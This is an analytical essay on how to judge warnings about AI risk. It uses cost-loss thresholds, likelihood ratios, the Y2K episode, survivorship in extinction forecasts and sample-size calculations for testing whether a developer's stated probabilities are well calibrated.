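Warnings can also harm those who give them. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its position on AI safety might bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The company also mentioned the risk of being "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to an Axios report quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's dispute with the Pentagon may lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. That dispute began when Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so it is evidence that a safety policy can harm a company, and only indirect evidence that a warning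 can.

Such gains and costs move a developer's threshold for warning. Suppose precautions against some failure of an AI model would cost the public $10 million and prevent a loss of $1 billion, so that the public's threshold is 1%. The developer would bear $100 million of the loss and none of the cost of the precautions. A warning would lose it $5 million in sales, but might also attract investment. If p is the probability of the failure, the developer profits from warning when p × $100 million, plus any new investment, exceeds the lost sales.

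| Lost sales | New investment | Developer's threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | None | 5% | It keeps quiet about risks of 1% to 5%, which the public would want to know about. |
| $5 million | $4.5 million | 0.5% | It warns of risks of 0.5% to 1%, which are not worth the public's precautions. |
| $5 million | $6 million | None | It profits from warning even if there is no risk. |

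Nobody outside the companies can fill in this table with real figures, and neither Anthropic nor its critics have offered any. The answer may also differ between risks at the same company. Warning of a dramatic future danger may attract investors, while warning of a defect in the current product mostly drives customers away. A company could therefore warn too readily about the first and too reluctantly about the second, which would fit Shoker's complaint.

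A company's share prospectus is a special case because the law requires it to list risks. Leaving out a risk that later occurs can lead to lawsuits, while adding one has little downside, so companies have reason to include even unlikely risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. A risk's inclusion is weak evidence that the company considers it likely. But Anthropic also presented its share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, so its warnings are partly a reason to invest.

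Employees also decide for themselves how likely a danger must be before they warn of it. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Few people would risk that much to warn of something they thought had a 1% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. His refusal is good evidence that he believes his estimate, but the estimate still needs support from evidence about AI.

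The same limit applies to accusations of self-interest. If a developer profits from warning, its decision to warn is weaker evidence that it thinks the harm is likely, so listeners should give more weight to the evidence it offers and less to that decision. But its profit doesn't change the public's threshold for acting. In the last row of the table, the developer would warn whether the risk was 0% or 20%, and the public should still act on a 20% risk.

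### Do enormous stakes justify any warning?

The threshold C/L shrinks as L grows, and if the harm is human extinction, it may be so low that almost any warning passes. Suppose we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, for a total of $80 quadrillion. An $80 billion precaution that was certain to prevent extinction would then be worth taking if the chance of extinction were at least one in a million. The threshold falls further if we also count future generations, and it falls to zero if we treat the loss as infinite. A standard that any warning can pass if the harm is large enough cannot be used to tell sound warnings from unsound ones.

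Concern about very large losses can justify acting even when the probability of the hazard is below C/L, and so accepting more false alarms, because that threshold minimises only the average loss. Stephenson gives an example in which a hazard strikes about one day in thirty and C/L is 10%. A forecaster who wants to minimise the average monthly loss should issue warnings on about 8% of the days when nothing happens, but one who wants to limit the loss in an unusually bad month should issue them on about 23% of those days.

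Stephenson also notes that losses have an upper limit, so C/L can't reach zero. If an event is rare enough, never taking the precaution therefore costs less on average than always taking it. This answers the infinite version of the objection, at least for anyone who accepts that the loss is finite. It doesn't help much with the finite version, because a threshold of one in a million is still extremely low.

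A more useful reply is that L includes only what the precaution would prevent. If the $80 billion programme would stop only one in a thousand of the possible extinctions, the threshold rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. A vague warning with no workable precaution has an L of zero, however terrible the harm, and no probability would justify spending money on it. (It might still justify research into what could be done.)

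The precaution may also carry enormous risks. Slowing AI development might delay a cure for a future plague, or allow a less careful developer to take the lead. If the precaution had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as the one it was meant to prevent, it would do more harm than good whenever the original danger was less likely than that. Anyone who counts the remote disasters a precaution might prevent also has to count those it might cause, and at such tiny probabilities nobody knows which risk is greater.

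A warning is useful when new evidence raises the probability of harm from below the threshold for acting to above it. If the stakes are so high that a precaution is worth taking even at the ordinary background risk, it is worth taking all the time, like fire insurance, and no warning is necessary. For rare harms, the evidence has to be very good. Suppose a harm strikes on one occasion in a million and the threshold is 1%. By Stephenson's formula, warnings are better than never acting only if they are about 10,000 times as frequent before the harm as on quiet occasions. A forecaster who catches half of the harms must therefore limit false alarms to about one quiet occasion in 20,000, which requires far more selective evidence than a general feeling of unease.

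The objection therefore succeeds against warnings that rely only on the size of the harm. It has less force against the best-known warnings about AI, because the probabilities in them are not tiny. Hubinger's figure is above 10%, and Nolan reports that Amodei estimates a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity. If those figures are right, effective precautions would be worth taking even if they were very expensive and we counted only the people alive today. The weak point of this argument is the figures, and Ball made that complaint about Hubinger's.

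## What does one non-event say about a stated probability?

Waiting to see what happens is the simplest way to check a figure like Hubinger's, but it is a very weak check on a single low-probability warning. We can work out how weak with a short calculation.

### The likelihood ratio of a non-event

Suppose an engineer warns that a dam has a 10% chance of failing this winter, while a sceptic puts the chance at 1%. Spring comes and the dam is still standing. If the engineer's figure was right, the probability of a quiet winter was 90%. If the sceptic's was right, it was 99%. Dividing 90% by 99% gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. For a warner who says p and a sceptic who says q, the likelihood ratio of a non-event is

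(1 − p) / (1 − q)

For the dam this is about 0.91. A ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the quiet winter favoured neither side.

To revise a probability with Bayes' rule, we multiply the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio. Someone who thought the engineer and the sceptic equally likely to be right started with odds of 1 to 1. After the quiet winter, the odds are 0.91 to 1, so the probability that the engineer is right has fallen from 50% to about 48%.

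The next table does the same for other warnings. It assumes that the sceptic always says 1%, that one of the two is right, and that we start from even odds.

| Warner says | Likelihood ratio of a non-event | Warner's chance of being right after a non-event | Warner's chance of being right if the harm occurs | Non-events that cancel one occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 50% | 67% | 68 |
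| 10% | 0.91 | 48% | 91% | 24 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% | 98% | 6 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% | 99% | 2 |

A single non-event is strong evidence against a forecast of 90% but very weak evidence against one of 10%. Jones writes that none of the AI industry's warnings has come to pass, but how much this counts against them depends on the probability stated in each warning, and most didn't include one.

If the dam fails, the evidence favours the engineer by ten to one, the ratio of 10% to 1%. It would take about 24 quiet winters to cancel that, because each one multiplies the engineer's odds by about 0.91, and 0.91 to the power of 24 is about 0.1. This method doesn't favour alarmists. Before the winter, someone who thinks the two forecasts equally likely to be right should put the probability of failure at 5.5%, halfway between them. The engineer's standing therefore has a 5.5% chance of rising from 50%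 to 91% and a 94.5% chance of falling to 48%. The average weighted by those chances is exactly 50%, so the expected change is zero.

A quiet winter gives very little support even to a sceptic who said that failure was impossible, since the ratio is then 0.90 instead of 0.91. If the dam breaks, the sceptic's claim is disproved.

The ratio compares two numbers and doesn't depend on the reasons behind them. If the engineer had picked the 10% at random, a quiet winter would still give a ratio of 0.91. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether the warning was reasonable when the engineer gave it.

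### Dangers that grow with each step

Critics of AI warnings seldom rely on one non-event. They point out that the same people also warned last time, and that nothing happened then either. How many failed warnings should discredit a forecaster is a statistical question. But Alexander's essay *Against the Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that for some dangers a careful person should expect a run of failures.

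In the essay's main example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug and the doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor warns against 250 mg and then against 500 mg, and the patient takes both doses and survives. The patient, who now thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

Some invented numbers help separate what is right in the patient's reasoning from what is wrong. Suppose that before the first dose, the doctor believes there is a 5% chance that the smallest lethal dose is 100 mg or less, a 10% chance that it is between 100 and 250 mg, 15% between 250 and 500 mg, 30% between 500 and 1,000 mg, and 40% that it is higher. The first dose, 100 mg, then has a 5% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives, the doctor can rule out the lowest range, so the chance that 250 mg will kill is 10 out of the remaining 95, or 11%.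 If the patient survives each dose in turn, the same calculation gives 18% for 500 mg and 43% for 1,000 mg.

The patient is right that surviving the small doses is reassuring. At the outset, the doctor would have put the chance that 1,000 mg was lethal at 60%, and that chance has now dropped to 43%. But the next dose is still far more dangerous than any before it, and the doctor always thought there was a 70% chance that the first three would be harmless. Releasing an AI model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, is similar to raising the dose.

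Alexander applies the idea to the war in Ukraine. Some people feared that Vladimir Putin would respond to new American weapons with a nuclear strike. After three deliveries with no nuclear strike, commentators said those fears had been refuted. Alexander compares a theory on which each new weapon carries a 2% chance of a nuclear strike with a theory on which the chance is zero. Under the first theory, the probability of three deliveries without a strike is 0.98³, or 94%, so someone who initially gave that theory a 50% probability should still give it 48.5%.

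Alexander raises the objection that this reasoning could excuse anything, using an invented character, Penny Panic, who warns before every election that the Republicans, if they win, will cancel elections and rule as dictators. Suppose you put the chance of that at 0.00001%, Penny puts it at 90%, and you think the two of you are equally likely to be right. Your blended estimate is 45%. After three Republican victories without a dictatorship, it should be 0.09%. This figure can be reconstructed from the chance of three failed warnings. If Penny's 90% were right, that chance would be 0.1³, or one in a thousand, so your trust in her falls from 50% to about 0.1%, and 90% of 0.1% is 0.09%. If Penny had said 2%, your trust in her would have fallen as slowly as it did in the theory about Putin.

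Alexander distinguishes the danger Penny warns about from the one the doctor warns about by whether the risk grows with each step. A drug must become toxic at some dose, and Fidel Castro, another of the essay's examples, had to die at some age, so each increase in dose or age raises the risk. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely at each successive election, so the estimate of that risk should stay the same until new evidence arrives.

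The distinction is sound, but Penny lost credibility because the stated probabilities were so high, not because the danger was constant. A doctor who had called each of the three small doses 90% likely to kill would have lost credibility just as fast. The higher the probability someone states, the more credibility they should lose when the event doesn't happen. Once you stop listening to them, what you should expect at the next step depends on how the danger changes from step to step. Alexander makes this second point about Castro. When a pundit wrongly says that Castro is about to die, you should go back to the life tables, which still give a higher risk for next year than for this one.

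### When should a warner give up?

Readers pointed out that the essay doesn't address someone who wrongly believes a danger is bound to arrive eventually. A good answer in Astral Codex Ten's comment section uses an example. Suppose you are 99% sure that something will happen during the next 1,000 days, with every day equally likely, and 1% sure that it never will. After one day without the event, your confidence has barely changed. After 500 days it is still 98%, but after 990 it has fallen to about 50%, because only 10 of the 1,000 possible days are left.

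The chance that it will happen tomorrow rises instead, from about 0.1% at the start to about 5% on day 990, because your remaining belief is now spread over only ten days. Someone in this position should become less confident in the prediction while preparing more urgently for the next day.

The hypotheses therefore have to include "never" from the beginning, and its probability rises each time the danger fails to appear. Alexander accepted this in reply. If Castro lived to 110, that should barely change anyone's belief that he is mortal, but if he were still alive at 150, it should change considerably. Another reader then asked what the equivalent of 150 would be for AI, where there is no life table and no point by which we clearly ought to be dead. The best reply was that one could choose a scale, such as time or the computing power used in training, and write down in advance how the risk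 is spread along it, which few people who warn about AI have done.

### Do warnings about AI belong with the growing dangers?

Strong evidence shows that the danger from AI hacking is growing. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models could manage only apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 but began completing tasks that need ten years' experience in 2025. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI found that a later version did so in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. The testing organisation METR estimates that AI capability in software engineering has doubled roughly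 every 4.2 months since late 2024, a pace that AISI considers consistent with its own results on hacking, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

On such a curve, the harmlessness of an older model is weak evidence that a newer one is harmless. Events in the autumn of 2026 also showed the risk of declaring a non-event too soon. On 3 November the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, when experts had not yet seen attacks increase, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the agency said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The rise had therefore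 begun before the warning, but experts had not yet detected it.

More capable attackers won't necessarily do more damage, because defenders have the same tools. The NCSC's chief said that software makers were now fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. A reader of Alexander's essay argued similarly that enough well-behaved AI systems could contain a dangerous new one if they had practice stopping slightly weaker dangerous ones.

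Extinction fits the pattern less well. In Alexander's list of growing dangers, Castro eventually has to die and the drug eventually has to be toxic, but the entry for AI is that it eventually has to be powerful. Power is a precondition for an AI catastrophe, and it is certainly growing, but whether sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone is disputed. One reader complained that the essay assumed it would. "Never" should therefore start with a much higher probability for extinction by AI than for the toxicity of a drug, and that probability should rise a little with each new generation of models that does no great harm.

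Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, observes that many people become much more worried each time a company releases an impressive new model. If they expected the progress, their estimates should already have included it. Likewise, someone who always expected the next model to be harmless has no reason to become much less worried when it is.

### When people act on the warning

So far we have assumed that nobody acts to reduce the danger. If people take precautions that remove a share r of the risk, the probability of the event falls from p to p × (1 − r).

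Suppose a warner puts the chance of harm at 50% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and we start out thinking each is equally likely to be right. Without precautions, a non-event lowers the probability that the warner is right from 50% to 34%, as in the table. If precautions remove 80% of the risk, the warner's claim implies a 10% chance of harm and the sceptic's a 0.2% chance. The likelihood ratio of a non-event is then 0.90, and the probability that the warner is right falls only to 47%, so waiting to see whether harm occurs barely tests even this bold forecast.

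The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation leaves little harm to see, which makes the preparation look unnecessary.

Usually nobody knows r. Suppose we think it equally likely that the precautions removed 80% of the risk and that they were useless. If the warner was right, the chance of a quiet outcome was then 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, and the non-event lowers the probability that the warner was right to 41%. The precautions partly excuse the warner, to a degree that depends on the evidence that they worked.

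Someone convinced that the danger was real will also, reasonably, take the quiet outcome as a sign that the precautions worked. In this example, that person's confidence that they worked rises from 50% to 64%. The sceptic's confidence hardly changes, because the sceptic thinks nothing was going to happen anyway. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree more about what the precautions achieved after seeing the same non-event.

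### The year 2000 problem

This happened on a large scale at the end of 1999. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s experts warned that payrolls, power stations and aircraft might fail together on 1 January. Few gave a probability. According to FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether it would be "a bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession.

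The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K repairs, and one journalist estimated that the whole world spent $500 billion. Very little then went wrong. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists delayed Medicare payments, double billing by credit card companies, a degraded spy satellite system and an outage at the Hong Kong Futures Exchange, but no serious disruption. The committee judged that the effort was justified.

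The calm in the United States could not settle the argument alone, because each side could explain it in its own way. But other places had prepared much less, and for them r should have been close to zero. The economist John Quiggin, who had doubted the warnings in print before the date, emphasizes these places in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He reports that Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and that much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Both countries came through without trouble, as did millions of small firms that had made no repairs.

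Defenders replied that these places had fewer computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that less advanced countries should have suffered more because they relied on older machines and programs. Another reply was that latecomers had borrowed others' solutions. Quiggin answers that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have done it too, instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion.

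The Senate committee had expected the good result at home but admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". That result should count against the warnings, because the committee's view of the danger had implied more disruption in countries that were behind in their preparations.

How much Italy's case counts depends on whether the country really was unprepared. Umpleby (2017), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, describes a January 2000 conference of the people who had managed the repairs. When Italy's coordinator finally began calling the main utilities, they told him the problem was already fixed. Multinational companies had been working with their Italian suppliers for some time, and nobody had told the government. In Russia and Ukraine, American and European engineers helped repair essential equipment, and operators ran some power stations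 by hand. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* adds that software companies distributed their corrections worldwide, so people who had done nothing were partly protected by others' work.

Some failures may also have gone unreported. Bennett told the Senate that some people abroad had been too embarrassed to mention theirs, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. The committee noticed that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many incidents in some of those countries. Still, a blackout in Rome would have been too visible to hide, unlike a faulty billing system.

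Small firms are a better comparison than Italy, because nobody else was repairing 23 million American businesses individually. Some of them must have benefited from updated software and a working electricity supply. But they also had many faults of their own, which they repaired as they appeared, an approach known as "fix on failure". In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had such faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The bug was common, but its effects were minor for most of the companies it affected.

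Evidence that does not depend on the outcome is even better. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts and industrial equipment, would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Anyone could have lowered their estimate of the danger then, before the new year.

Quiggin also treats 1999 as an early test. The consultancy Gartner, a leading source of the warnings, expected about 35% of all failures to occur that year, as organisations began to handle dates in 2000. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system, so Quiggin concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. That conclusion is a little too strong. Assuming failures were independent, someone who expected twenty critical failures in total should have expected about seven in 1999, with a less than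 0.1% chance of seeing none. But for someone who expected three in total, the chance of seeing none in 1999 was about 35%. The absence of reported critical failures that year was therefore good evidence against a general collapse, but weak evidence against a handful of serious accidents.

A probability of a few percent might have been enough to justify Y2K repairs to critical systems. Umpleby says repairs usually cost less than 1% of an organisation's operating revenue. If a failure would have cost half a year's revenue, a repair costing 1% was worth making once the probability of failure exceeded 2%, the cost-loss threshold. A software engineer who commented on Quiggin's *Y2K*, a blog post written 25 years after the event, recalled finding faults in laboratory systems that served millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin did not dispute such cases. He complained about organisations with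 nothing critical to protect, including his own, which was told to check its microwave ovens.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Senate committee defends the spending on the evidence of 1998 and early 1999, while Quiggin thinks the evidence for a cheaper strategy was available early in 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. Australia's Treasury also had doubts at the time. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that Treasury could not understand why Germany and Japan were rated high-risk, and that it considered a loss of public confidence the greatest immediate threat. The warnings were probably reasonable about critical systems in large organisations when they were first given. They overstated the risk of general breakdown, and by late 1999 there was good reason to know that.

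### "Our warning worked"

Quiggin also noticed that the officials who recommended the repairs ran little risk, because if nothing went wrong they could always credit the repairs. An explanation that is available whatever happens needs some restrictions.

Precautions make a non-event less informative, so they protect the warner from losing much credibility, but they don't make it evidence in the warner's favor. In the example with an 80% reduction, the warner fell from 50% to 47%, and no value of r would have produced a rise. Someone who says "nothing happened, so we were right" is therefore claiming support that the non-event can't provide.

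People must also have taken the precautions. If a developer asks the industry to slow down, the industry carries on, and no disaster follows, the developer can't credit a slowdown that didn't happen. It may credit something else, such as better monitoring, but then it has to say what the monitoring caught. The Queensland engineer could name the faulty systems, but a claim that some unspecified vigilance prevented some unspecified disaster has no such support.

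It helps most if the warner gives two probabilities at the start, one if people act and one if they don't. Someone who says "50% if we do nothing, 10% if we make these repairs" cannot choose a convenient r afterwards. Places that ignore the advice are then a fair test of the 50%, provided somebody checks what they actually did before the deadline, which nobody had properly done for Italy.

### Warnings of extinction

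Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate as ">10% within the next decade". Jones and several headline writers shortened this to 10%. The difference matters because "more than 10%" covers both 11% and 90%, and a decade without the event would be weak evidence against 11% but strong evidence against 90%.

Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger also said current risks are low, so we should expect a calm 2026 if the warning is right. Even if we read the warning as exactly 10% and spread the risk evenly over the ten years, one quiet year would lower our credence in Hubinger's estimate, as against a sceptic's 1%, only from 50% to 49.8%. If most of the risk comes late, a quiet year early on would lower it even less.

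A full decade without a catastrophe would bring it down to 48% by 2036, just as for the dam. But people could record a dam failure, whereas if AI kills everyone in 2033, nobody will be left to record that Hubinger was right.

Survival counts as evidence exactly as much as any other non-event, even though a survivor could never observe anything else. Suppose there are 2,000 inhabited planets. On half of them AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, and on the other half a 1% chance. Ten years later, 900 of the riskier planets and 990 of the safer ones still have inhabitants. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they are on should put the chance that it is a riskier one at 900 in 1,890, or 48%, down from 50%.

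But critics on all 1,890 surviving planets, including the 900 where the 10% warning was accurate, can truthfully say that no prophecy of extinction has ever come true. The success rate of past extinction warnings is zero wherever anyone is alive to calculate it, so we can't use it to judge whether the warnings were too high.

This protection covers only harms that would leave no witnesses. It doesn't excuse people who forecast a war that would end European civilization, which is on Mueller's list of failed prophecies, because survivors elsewhere could have recorded it. It also doesn't excuse people who forecast mass unemployment, which is on Jones's list, because that would be in the official statistics.

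The calibration of extinction forecasts can't be tested either, because nobody could record the successes. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that there are no comparable predictions to check such a forecast against, and that being right about elections doesn't prove somebody is right about extinction. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go further and complain that the best-known book predicting extinction offers little evidence for its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If so, that is a serious fault, and readers could find it on the day of publication. Unfalsifiability alone is a weaker objection because it applies equally to sceptics, as nobody will ever record that an estimate of 1% was too low.

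Axios describes the warnings of September 2026 as "impossible to validate or appraise". Nobody can validate them by waiting, but people can appraise the reasons for them and ask for predictions about nearer events that people would survive to check. Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" (quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns 25 percent chance AI threatens job losses*), but that prediction has neither a clear event nor a deadline. By contrast, according to the headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The headline gives no probability, but by November 2028 people should be able to say whether such attacks occurred.

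A shorter-term prediction helps to settle the larger dispute only if the two sides disagree about it. Suppose people who fear extinction give such attacks a 95% chance and sceptics give them 80%. If the attacks happen, the likelihood ratio favours the worried side by only about 1.2 to one (95% to 80%), but if they don't, it favours the sceptics by four to one (20% to 5%).

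## How many resolved warnings are needed to test a developer's calibration?

A single near-term prediction can shift the odds on which of two camps is right, but it can't show whether events a developer gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. To check that, outsiders need many resolved warnings with stated probabilities, and a rule for comparing those probabilities with what happened.

### The test and the Brier score

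The usual rule is a significance test. We assume that the developer's probabilities are right and work out how often a result at least as extreme as the real one would occur. If it would occur less than 5% of the time, we reject the probabilities. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) gives the statistician Ronald Fisher's reasoning: either the assumption was false or something improbable happened, and we can largely discount the second explanation. The 5% is also the risk of wrongly rejecting a developer's probabilities, so someone who tests twenty perfectly calibrated developers should expect to reject up to one of them.

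The statistics text *Calibration and Sharpness* gives the example of a meteorologist who forecasts an 80% chance of rain on 100 different days. If the 80% is right and the days are independent, about 80 of them should be wet, and the number will fall between 72 and 88 about 97% of the time. A count of 75 wet days is therefore no reason to distrust the meteorologist, but a count of 60 is a very good reason.

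The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, define it as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Suppose a developer warns of three harms at 10%, 20% and 50%, and only the last one happens. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, so the Brier score is their average, 0.10.

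The Brier score penalises exaggeration of small risks very lightly. If a type of harm happens 5% of the time, a developer who always says 5% will score 0.0475 on average, and one who always says 10% will score 0.0500. The difference, 0.0025, is the square of the 0.05 error. In a short record, luck affects the score far more than this exaggeration does. Among twenty warnings, one harm more or less changes either developer's score by at least 0.04.

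### How many non-events in a row?

The simplest record to test is one in which no harms occurred. If a developer gives n independent warnings, each with probability p of coming true, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10%, the chance that 28 warnings in a row don't come true is 5.2%, and for 29 it is 4.7%, so it takes at least 29 to reject the stated probability at the 5% level. The second column of this table gives the minimum for other probabilities. The third column shows how many warnings it takes to detect that the true risk is only half the stated one.

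| Stated probability | Non-events in a row that reject it | Warnings needed to detect a true risk half as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 2,000 |
| 5% | 59 | about 380 |
| 10% | 29 | about 180 |
| 20% | 14 | about 80 |
| 50% | 5 | 23 |
| 90% | 2 | 7 |

Dividing 3 by the probability approximates the second column, giving 300 for 1% and 30 for 10%. The approximation is accurate for small probabilities but too high for large ones. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Doctors know it as the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983. If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so a treatment that has harmed none of 100 patients might still harm about 3% of future patients.

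If a developer issued one independent warning a month, each giving a 10% probability, it would take almost two and a half years with none of the predicted events happening before the test rejected that figure. At 1%, it would take 25 years.

The run also has to be the developer's whole record. A developer who gives 300 warnings, each correctly putting the risk at 10%, has almost an 80% chance of at least one run of 29 warnings with no harm. A critic who quoted only that run and left out the 30 or so harms would reject a perfectly calibrated forecaster.

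### Detecting exaggeration

Developers are more plausibly accused of exaggerating dangers than of inventing them, and a moderate exaggeration is much harder to detect than a gross one. If a developer gives 29 warnings at 10% each, the test will reject that figure only if none of the harms happens. The chance of that is 75% if the true risk is 1%, but only 23% if the true risk is 5%, so the test will miss the smaller exaggeration about three times in four.

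A test's power is its chance of detecting an error of a given size, and statisticians usually aim for 80%. If a developer states a 10% risk when the true risk is 5%, we need about 180 resolved warnings to reach that power. If the 10% is right, harm should follow 18 of the 180 warnings on average, and there is a 4.6% chance of 11 or fewer harms. We can reject the 10% if there are 11 or fewer. If the true risk is 5%, the average is nine harms, and the chance of 11 or fewer is 81%.

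For a stated probability p and a true probability q, the standard approximation is

n = [(1.645 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q)]²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 10% and 5% it gives 183. The gap between p and q is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of warnings. For example, telling a true 7.5% from a stated 10% takes about 820. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for exaggeration. A test that also looked for understatement would need about 240 warnings instead of 180.

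### A record of twelve warnings

Real records mix warnings with different probabilities. Suppose a developer has given twelve independent warnings, six at 5%, four at 20% and two at 50%, and all have resolved without the harm occurring. If the probabilities were right, the expected number of harms was 6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.1. A critic could fairly say that the developer has been wrong all twelve times and that about two of the harms should have happened.

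If the developer's probabilities were right, the chance of no harms at all was 0.95⁶ × 0.8⁴ × 0.5², or 7.5%. That is low enough to be suspicious, but it isn't below 5%, so the test doesn't reject the probabilities. The test could never have caught this developer exaggerating, because even if all twelve dangers were imaginary, there would still have been zero harms and the result would have been the same 7.5%. The test would have rejected the probabilities only if there had been five or more harms, which had a 2.8% chance and would have been evidence that the developer was understating the risks.

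The two warnings with the highest probability, both at 50%, provide most of the evidence. On their own they cut the chance of a clean record to 25%, while all six at 5% cut it only to 74%. One more non-event at 50% would have brought the overall chance below the 5% threshold, which would otherwise have taken eight more at 5%.

The Brier score doesn't help here, because a good score doesn't by itself show that the probabilities were right. This record scores 0.056, where lower is better, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster with the same twelve probabilities would score 0.119 on average. The developer's score is better than expected because none of the harms occurred. A sceptic who gave every harm a 1% chance would score 0.0001. The score is useful for comparing people who forecast the same events.

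Medical statisticians face the same problem, with far more data, when they check a model that predicts patients' risks. In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024) measure the information in a set of forecasts by adding up p × (1 − p), where p is the forecast probability. This is 0.25 for a forecast of 50% but less than 0.05 for one of 5%. They simulated well-calibrated models 10,000 times in each of twelve settings. Their tests wrongly rejected these models at close to the intended 5% rate only when the total was about 30 or more. Reaching that total took roughly 140 to 260 patients, of whom 40 to 72 had the event. The total for the twelve warnings is 1.4, so a developer who kept to the same mix of probabilities would need about 250 warnings to reach 30.

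That threshold applies to formulas that assume a large sample. With a short record, we can calculate the chances exactly, as we did for the twelve warnings, but doing so doesn't add any information to the record.

The number of forecasts needed depends on the type of error. Strähl and Ziegel (2015), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, simulated tests of whether a forecaster has ignored information available to a rival. In one example, the rival knew how variable each outcome would be and the forecaster had only a rough idea. The test detected this 16% of the time with 50 forecasts and 53% of the time with 200. In another example, the forecaster ignored changes in the average outcome, and 50 forecasts were almost always enough to detect it. These were forecasts of a quantity such as inflation, where each outcome usually gives more information than the yes or no that resolves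 a warning.

### Warnings that share a cause

The numbers so far apply only if the warnings are independent, and a developer's warnings seldom are. A company might warn that its next model could help people write malware, find unpatched software and break into hospital networks. All three harms depend on how good the model is at hacking, so if one doesn't occur, the others probably won't either.

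Correlation measures how closely events go together, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if either all of them happen or none does. For n warnings with the same correlation r between every pair, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With twenty warnings and a correlation of r = 0.3, the effective sample size is 20 / 6.7, or about three. More warnings of the same kind barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. Even a thousand would be equivalent to only about 3.3 independent warnings.

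An invented example shows how badly it can mislead to treat related warnings as independent. Suppose there is a 27% chance that a new model will be good enough to make a whole family of crimes possible. If it is, each crime has a 37% chance of happening within the year, and if it isn't, none of them will happen. Each crime then has a 10% chance overall, and the correlation between any two is 0.3. The developer warns of 29 of these crimes and accurately gives each a 10% chance. If the crimes were independent, the chance that none of them happened would be below 5%. Here it is 73%, because there is a 73% chance that the model isn't good enough. Three independent warnings at 10% would have the same chance of all coming to nothing.

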